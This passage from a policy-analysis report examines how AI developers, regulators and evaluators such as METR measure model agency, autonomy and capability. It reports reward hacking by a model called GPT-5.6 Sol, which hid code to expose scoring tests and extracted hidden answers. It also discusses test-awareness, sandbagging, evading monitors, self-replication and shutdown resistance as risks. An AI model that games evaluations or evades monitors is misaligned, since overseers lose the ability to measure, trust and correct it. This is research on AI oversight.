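| 3.1, April 2026 | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Tracked level, below the critical ones | Regular risk assessments and a process for accepting the remaining risk |

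Version 2.0 came closest to deciding a level by experiment. Google proposed making two successive safety cases. In the first, it would argue that a model was below Level 1 and so couldn't substantially undermine human control. If that argument failed, Google would rely on an automated monitor in the second. Testers would check the monitor in a "control evaluation" by trying to get harmful behavior past it. Once the monitor could no longer pass, Google would treat the model as having reached Level 2. The level therefore depended on the monitor as well as the model, and a better monitor could have kept the same model below Level 2.

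Version 3.0 kept both levels but left out this procedure. Google described the misalignment section as "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for deciding whether the risk at either level was acceptable. A model could in principle have reached Level 2 without the framework requiring Google to delay it.

In version 3.1, Google replaced the two levels with a single one for stealth and situational awareness, defined almost the same way as the old Level 1. A model reaches the new level when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The only notable change to the definition is that situational awareness is now the ability to "discover", rather than "work out", the details of the deployment setting. The level's name no longer includes instrumental reasoning, but its definition still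 does.

The level's practical status has changed more than its wording. Google now calls it a Tracked Capability Level, a new category for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches the level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. It can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough or the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make misalignment harmful. Unlike a critical level, a tracked level doesn't require a safety case, and Google can continue developing the model without first showing that the risk is acceptable.

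Under the second route to acceptance, a model's propensity directly affects the decision to release it. Google could use a measure of goal-directedness to support an argument that a model is safe because it does not pursue goals of its own. But Google names no such measure and sets no threshold for "very unlikely".

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a GovAI member writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the earlier trigger but calls the new definition "notably vague". The critic considers this level arguably the most important of those tracked to get right, but it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

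Google has applied nearly identical wording before, when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against both of the older levels. But the company chose to run those tests, and the framework neither commits it to repeating them nor states what result would be too high. The phrase "cannot rule out" adds to the uncertainty, because a cautious reader might apply it to any capable model, while a more confident one would wait for a demonstration.

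Google also removed a number from one of its research thresholds. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of acceleration that would cross the threshold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Both versions also list agency, alongside tool use and reasoning, among the general capabilities that a risk assessment has to evaluate. The glossary added in version 3.1 does not define agency or instrumental reasoning.

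The framework clearly takes vocabulary from research on instrumental convergence. That research may also have influenced test design, because a model would need stealth and situational awareness to act on an instrumental plan against its overseers. Any such influence would come from the general argument. The framework's levels do not use the reward functions, environments or averages over goals that make POWER a formal measure.

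### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses similar topics in its research categories, which the company studies but has not yet given full thresholds. "Long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions toward serious harm without human direction. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Other categories cover sandbagging and undermining safeguards. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts much the same behaviors, but OpenAI describes them as abilities and does not score them.

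Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts its numbers in the threshold for automated AI research. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement is that it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. This measures the speed of a company's research, which depends on chips and staff as well as models. OpenAI's wording on agency therefore reaches only the vocabulary degree, although a better measure would clearly fit its requirement that a tracked capability be measurable.

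### Goal pursuit in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models carry "systemic risk", broadly the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies can fulfill these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission lets companies rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online version of the text.

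The Code refers to goal pursuit more directly than any of the other rules. One of its appendices lists sources of systemic risk that companies have to consider, and separates capabilities from propensities. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists evading human oversight as an example of a capability, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent as examples of propensities. The full list of propensities also has one entry that covers "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "power-seeking".

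The Code puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, which suggests that its drafters borrowed the terms from research, but it doesn't define either one. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the Code by counting how often a model takes resources it wasn't given, calculating MEG for a chosen goal, or having experts read transcripts.

The Code also requires each company to define measurable risk tiers, which play the same role as capability thresholds. Companies must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or other suitable metrics. So a company could lawfully write a tier that combined an ability to evade oversight with a goal-directedness score. None of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI includes such a tier.

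A company that tried would have to meet the Code's standards for evaluation. Its results must be internally valid, meaning accurate within the test itself. The company can show this with large enough samples, statistical tests and repeated runs under different prompts and environments. The results must also be externally valid, meaning they can represent behavior outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

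Current agency measures would probably have the most trouble meeting the standard of external validity. The block-stacking study that introduced GD did not compare its scores with the same models' behavior in real use. It also used hints in most of its tasks, and varying the strength of prompts, which the Code emphasizes, would show how much such choices matter. The same standard applies to any test of a model's propensities, including the simpler ones that companies already use.

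The drafters' definition of deception, a related concept, covers behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including cases where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the model's behavior with and without signs that it is being tested, without having to decide whether the model has a goal.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies must go through the Code's risk management process for every major deployment decision, such as a release in the EU or a significant update. The Code's reference to goal pursuit could therefore influence how companies design tests for many models. So far, the published frameworks mention goal pursuit but give no evidence that it has influenced test design.

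### Laws that use training compute

The EU, California and New York use the number of arithmetic operations in training to decide which models to regulate. A treaty proposed by a group of researchers would use the same measure to decide which models to prohibit.

| Text | Operations in training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk |
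| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Prohibition |

If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 such chips about 97 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 300 chips the same time.

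Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two people with the same records should get about the same answer. It meets this report's definition of a formal measure, but it isn't a measure of agency. It counts the operations used to train a model and doesn't show how improbable the model's achievements are or what the model pursues. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations could differ greatly in both respects, for example if one only predicts text and the other has also learned to complete long tasks with a computer.

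Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, and the criteria it may consider include the model's level of autonomy. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" too. But the Act provides no scale for autonomy, so officials would have to judge it from benchmarks and other evidence.

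California's law addresses loss of control in words. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One route to such harm that it lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including cases where a model, outside a test, uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess the risk of a model circumventing oversight when staff use it internally.

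These duties depend on events and on the developer's own assessment, so no one has to measure how agentic a model is. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds, so they could include one for goal-directedness, but it doesn't encourage them to. Anthropic uses its own plain-language meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its scaling policy and addresses the statutory definition in a separate compliance document.

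New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The version they had passed that June counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this provided evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. Like California's law, that version described an observable event and gave no scale for autonomy. Neither state's law clearly draws on formal work on agency, even in its vocabulary.

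The main weakness of these triggers is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model above California's threshold still has to publish a safety framework. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report at release, would not automatically cover a more capable model below the threshold.

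Two recent proposals in Washington rely on other triggers. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request, according to a statement by the company's head of federal affairs that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill follows the same logic as the developers' own frameworks, except that a judge would make the final decision.

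The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban on traits depends more on definitions than a reporting duty does, because a company needs to know before training whether its model would be illegal. The magazine Reason has argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A formal measure could clarify which systems are banned, but only if legislators, companies and courts could agree on how to calculate it.

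### A treaty from the theorists of optimization

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, produced much of the early theory of optimization and agency, including work on quantilizers. In 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI prematurely. The agreement limits training compute, even though MIRI would be the organization most likely to propose a legal limit on optimization power.

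The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one tenth of the EU's figure and one hundredth of California's. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Countries would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities open to inspection. The draft would also restrict some AI research, to stop developers from getting around the limits with more efficient methods.

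Measuring compute makes sense for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Inspectors can count chips, measure a data center's electricity use and estimate how many operations it could have performed. To calculate bits of optimization, they would need a preference ordering and a default distribution over outcomes, and a government accused of cheating could dispute both. They would also need access to the finished model, which would exist only after the training the treaty is meant to prevent.

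So the theory helps explain why MIRI wants a limit, since the institute fears systems that are very good at reaching goals nobody intended, but it doesn't supply the quantity to limit or a test for compliance. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer countable inputs and would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies couldn't escape by relabeling their work. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

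### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each developer adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. Pretraining loss, another formal quantity, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It is equivalent to the logarithm of perplexity.

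If developers adopted this plan, they would use a formal measure to set a threshold for a safety decision, which is the strongest degree of influence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers loss a good candidate for one of the measures developers should track. A METR staff member quoted there is unsure that loss is the right metric for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. Loss reflects those gains, but a count of operations does not.

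But loss measures prediction, and Kaplan objects that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The difference is large. The figures below, which IT之家 reports from Kaplan's post, compare loss with a capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally, a single score estimated from many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
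|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss alone could also make the problem of agency worse. Kaplan warns that it might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that flawed rewards can directly teach agents to pursue high scores or behave in other misaligned ways. The limit would then restrict the stage of training that produces a text predictor, while developers put more effort into the stage that optimizes it for rewards. KL divergence from the pretrained model would measure some of the change from that later stage, but a small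 divergence doesn't rule out a serious failure.

Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability benchmarks run after all training ends and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Others would track how much AI is speeding up research, place outside auditors inside companies, and require a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The monitoring test comes closest to the concern behind agency measures. Like Google's new level for stealth, it measures what a model can do without first measuring how strongly the model pursues a goal.

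## Task-based autonomy tests and capability indices, and why developers chose them

Kaplan would rather judge a finished model by what it can do than by its pretraining loss. The two main measures of capability are now METR's estimate of the length of task that a model can complete and Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, builds its index by combining many benchmark results.

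### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task, regardless of how fast the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

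The model then attempts each task six times, with tools for working on a computer. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. In terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the odds are even, which means a 50% chance. Suppose a model gets these results:

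| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so β is 1. The odds would be even at 2 hours, which is the model's 50% time horizon, although none of these tasks has that length. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

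GPT-5's success rate varied among tasks of similar length. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since people who know a project well work faster. A thousand separate 1-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

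The estimates are also imprecise. In January METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This widened the intervals by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon without changing the rate of growth.

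### The capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. The method, called item response theory, gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores.

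Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The model's capability is then about 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. If we set the first benchmark's difficulty at 140, the second's is 160 and the model's capability is 150. Another model that scores 50% on the second benchmark has a capability of 160, even if it was never tested on the first.

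*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists this tolerance of missing results among the index's advantages. Evaluators can also add harder benchmarks as models improve, so the index saturates more slowly than any single test. Barry (2026) changed Epoch's statistical method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, partly because the uncertainty in a score is harder to estimate than the score itself.

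Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, from internal as well as external benchmarks. The company uses it to ask whether its progress has sped up. It picks a date, called the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores of its best models before that date and another to those after it, and compares the two:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

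A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. The ratio can depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, a ratio of about 1.9. Moving the breakpoint to Claude Opus 4.6 gave slopes of 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second ratio depended almost entirely on one new model.

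By November there were more models to compare. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR put the ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with a breakpoint in October 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

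Epoch AI had already found that progress on its public index accelerated by 90%, beginning in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated that year, but by 40% and starting in October.

A more basic difficulty is that the slope ratio can mislead unless a point on the index represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The size of a point doesn't matter, since doubling every score would leave the ratio unchanged. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. If a point above 150 represented half as much extra ability as a point below 150, an apparent doubling of the pace could be no acceleration. The ratio is still useful as a warning, but other evidence is also needed to judge whether AI has crossed a threshold that depends on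 a doubled pace, like Anthropic's for AI research.

### Kaplan's case for testing finished models

Jakub Pachocki argues for loss as a measure partly because models quickly saturate benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas the company has tracked loss throughout. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

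But nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that loss does not correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows how low it can go. Developers also measure loss on different text, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and expects developers to find ways around a loss limit, because a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to optimize it. Mowshowitz had complained four days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan named the capabilities index as one of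 several checks.

The whole package is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. A capability index is not enough for that, because it doesn't show whether people could catch a model misbehaving. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledged that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads their written reasoning would miss it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Kaplan still expects monitors to catch specific acts, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, provided developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow.

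### Formal measures of ability

The time horizon and the capabilities index are also formal quantities, and evaluators can calculate both for a large language model, which they can't do for several agency measures.

These tests and indices measure ability. The evaluator assigns the goal, and the score is based on how often the model reaches it. A long time horizon does require some persistence, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour will fail most 8-hour tasks. But a model could equally fail because it lacks a skill, and the time horizon doesn't separate these two causes, whereas GD is meant to.

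The time horizon is also loosely related to optimization power. Typing random commands would almost never fix a complicated program, so a model that fixes one has exerted many bits of optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. METR instead measures difficulty in hours of human work, so it doesn't need to choose a default process and estimate its tiny chance of success. Hours also reflect how much work a problem takes, which bits don't measure.

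### Reasons that evaluators give

METR's June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives its most direct explanation of why it tested capabilities and not alignment (METR, 2026). METR considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, since a model that can't carry out a dangerous plan is safe in that respect, whatever its goals. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

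Evaluators can also design task tests around particular routes to harm. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it considered three: the model could automate AI research, copy itself and operate outside human control, or carry out strategic sabotage. For each route, an evaluator can identify the abilities a model would need and build tasks that require them. The biological tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes also start from a route to harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states the more general aim of finding better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

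Task tests connect more directly to harm than goal-directedness scores do, because an evaluator can put the feared action, or a harmless version of it, in the test. To use a goal-directedness score, a developer would need an argument that a model scoring 0.9 is more likely to copy itself than one scoring 0.6, and the theory behind the score doesn't provide one.

Outsiders can also understand the results. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR set out to provide credible outside evaluations that would help the public and policymakers follow the pace of AI. Two hours of work is much easier for most people to understand than a score of 2.4 nats. But the familiar unit is probably one reason so many people misread the horizon as the time an AI spends working alone.

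METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can partly reproduce the work and check the trend. But some tasks are private, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

### Reasons that have to be inferred

No developer seems to have published a comparison between task tests and agency measures. The documents give evaluators' reasons for valuing the tests, but they don't show that anyone considered MEG or POWER and rejected it. The rest of the explanation for developers' choice is therefore inference, though some of it follows closely from how the tests work.

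The most important inferred reason for choosing task tests is that they require no assumptions about the model's goals. METR tells the model what to do and checks the result with software. MEG and the agents-and-devices method require the evaluator to supply candidate goals, and can miss a goal the evaluator left out. A hidden goal doesn't affect a capability result unless it leads the model to fail on purpose.

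Task tests also give developers results soon enough to use. METR needs at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, including repairs and checks for cheating. It has measured time horizons for models going back to 2019, so a developer can immediately compare a new model with earlier ones. Published GD scores cover only eight models from early 2025.

Commercial interest probably helped too. Customers pay for models that can finish long jobs, and the newspaper describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for the longest time horizon. A company therefore has reason to run such tests and to get the best performance out of its model, as a safety evaluator would. Competition also gives companies a reason to train for the test. Few customers would ask for a POWER calculation, and a company might not want to advertise a model's tendency to seek resources.

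### Models that outgrow the tests

A time horizon is reliable only while a model still fails many of the long tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and a new model completes 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is 64 hours if the slope β is 1, 32 hours if β is 2, and 256 hours if β is 0.5. Only the shorter tasks could show which β is right, but the predicted success rates on those are close. For 4-hour tasks they are 94%, 98% and 89% respectively, and a few faulty tasks could hide the difference.

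METR has run into this problem. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In April, the journalist Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

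An index can still give a number at that level. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* describes a predicted time horizon of 40.3 hours for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April, which METR hadn't tested. But the prediction assumes that the past relation between the index and the time horizon still holds, and the horizon tests could no longer be used to check that.

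New tasks may not solve the problem for long. Timing several people on a 40-hour task takes weeks of professional work, and METR would need many such tasks. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubts that METR can create enough similar software tasks to keep up. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons.

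Other critics think the horizons are too long. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

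These criticisms are compatible, because a time horizon can understate a model's ability on a large, well-specified programming project and overstate it on a week of ordinary office work. For a safety decision, it matters which kind of work a dangerous plan would resemble, and the answer is probably different for breaking into a server than for running a covert operation for months.

### Cheating and recognizing tests

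GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard software. In one case, it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
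|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, leaving little to determine the end of the curve. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged the model's abilities from other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and from the long-term trend.

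No way of scoring a run in which the model cheats is obviously right. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success assumes that the same trick would work outside the test.

Another problem is that models that recognize tests might deliberately do badly on them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another organization that tests models for safety, found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. Sol's written reasoning alone can't show whether it noticed fewer tests or noticed them without mentioning it.

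### Ability without propensity

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it stops when a rule forbids what it is trying to do. METR learned that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior by observing the model itself and by reviewing incidents that OpenAI disclosed, neither of which is included in the time horizon.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had evidently been able to notice. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that an evaluator can't rule this out by testing a model before release, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

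Developers have begun counting what models do at work. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that live monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in total. A count like this comes from real work and needs no theory of agency, but it covers only behavior that the monitors flag as bad.

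Scores for misaligned behavior in tests are harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being evaluated. Some of the improvement could therefore be good behavior that occurs only in tests.

### METR's current position

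In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR's November update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

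In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers, who scored them, judged none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These tasks are far from saturated, and they resemble the part of AI research that models have not yet taken over, such as choosing what to study.

Task tests lose some of their appeal when experts have to judge the answers, because scoring is slower and another group of experts might disagree. It's also unclear how many hours of human work a good research idea is worth. METR can keep its tests difficult by moving to work that software can't score, but the results will then be harder for outsiders to repeat.

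The alternative is to study AI's effects inside a company. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using interviews and staff polls as well as benchmark scores. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, according to the company's own automation index.

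Such evidence is closer to the harm in question than any test score, but outsiders can check very little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it.

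### Whether agency measures would do better

Saturation would affect agency measures too. The best models of early 2025 were already close to the top of the GD scale, and MEG also has a maximum. Bits of optimization have no maximum, but high values, like long time horizons, are hard to estimate without sufficiently difficult tasks. Measuring a 40-bit result by sampling would also require running the default process about a trillion times to see it succeed once.

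Cheating would distort these measures at least as much. Suppose random choices earn 12 points on a task, and an honest model using all its ability would earn 16. A model that gets 20 by exploiting a bug has a GD of (20 − 12)/(16 − 12), or 2, and so looks twice as goal-directed as the honest model. The evaluator would have to decide whether the cheating counts. METR faced the same decision, and got three different horizons depending on how it treated cheating.

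MEG could help an evaluator tell whether a model is trying to pass the checker or to solve the task as intended. The evaluator would calculate it for each goal. If the goal of passing the checker predicted the model's choices much better, that would be evidence that the model was pursuing it. The evaluator would need tasks where the two goals lead to different actions, but on those tasks, counting how often the model cheats would give much the same information with less work.

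A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a more serious problem for agency measures than for capability tests. A model can deliberately fail a capability test, but it can't complete a task beyond its ability except by cheating. So if it completes a dangerous task without cheating, the evaluator knows it has the ability. A propensity can be faked in either direction, and a model that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test. MEG and GD are calculated from behavior, so faked good behavior would affect them in the same way as real good behavior. Measures based on a model's internal activity might avoid this, but so far researchers have used probes mainly to find goals they had supplied themselves.

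Agency measures address propensity directly, which capability tests can't do however much they improve. Measuring propensity is also becoming more necessary as the tests saturate. While a model fails at the tasks a disaster would require, its developer can argue that it is safe without knowing its goals. Once the model succeeds, or the tests can no longer show that it would fail, the developer has to argue that the model won't do harm or that people would stop it in time. METR expects alignment to become more important for the same reason.

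That is a reason to want any evidence about propensity, and there are simpler ways to get it than measuring agency. Counts of forbidden shortcuts, tests of whether a model can evade a monitor, and records of blocked actions all produce numbers for current models without a theory of goals. A developer would have reason to prefer GD or MEG if it predicted misbehavior that these simpler measures miss, but the published experiments didn't test this.

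## Five decisions and the evidence each one used

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained some of their safety decisions in enough detail for outsiders to see what evidence they used. Five of these decisions, made between 2023 and 2026, cover most of what a developer can decide about a model: whether to release it, whether it has crossed a threshold, who may use it, whether to withdraw it, and when to start training its successor.

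### GPT-4's release in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 six months before any developer had a safety framework, so the company had no capability threshold to apply. It gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI asked ARC to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

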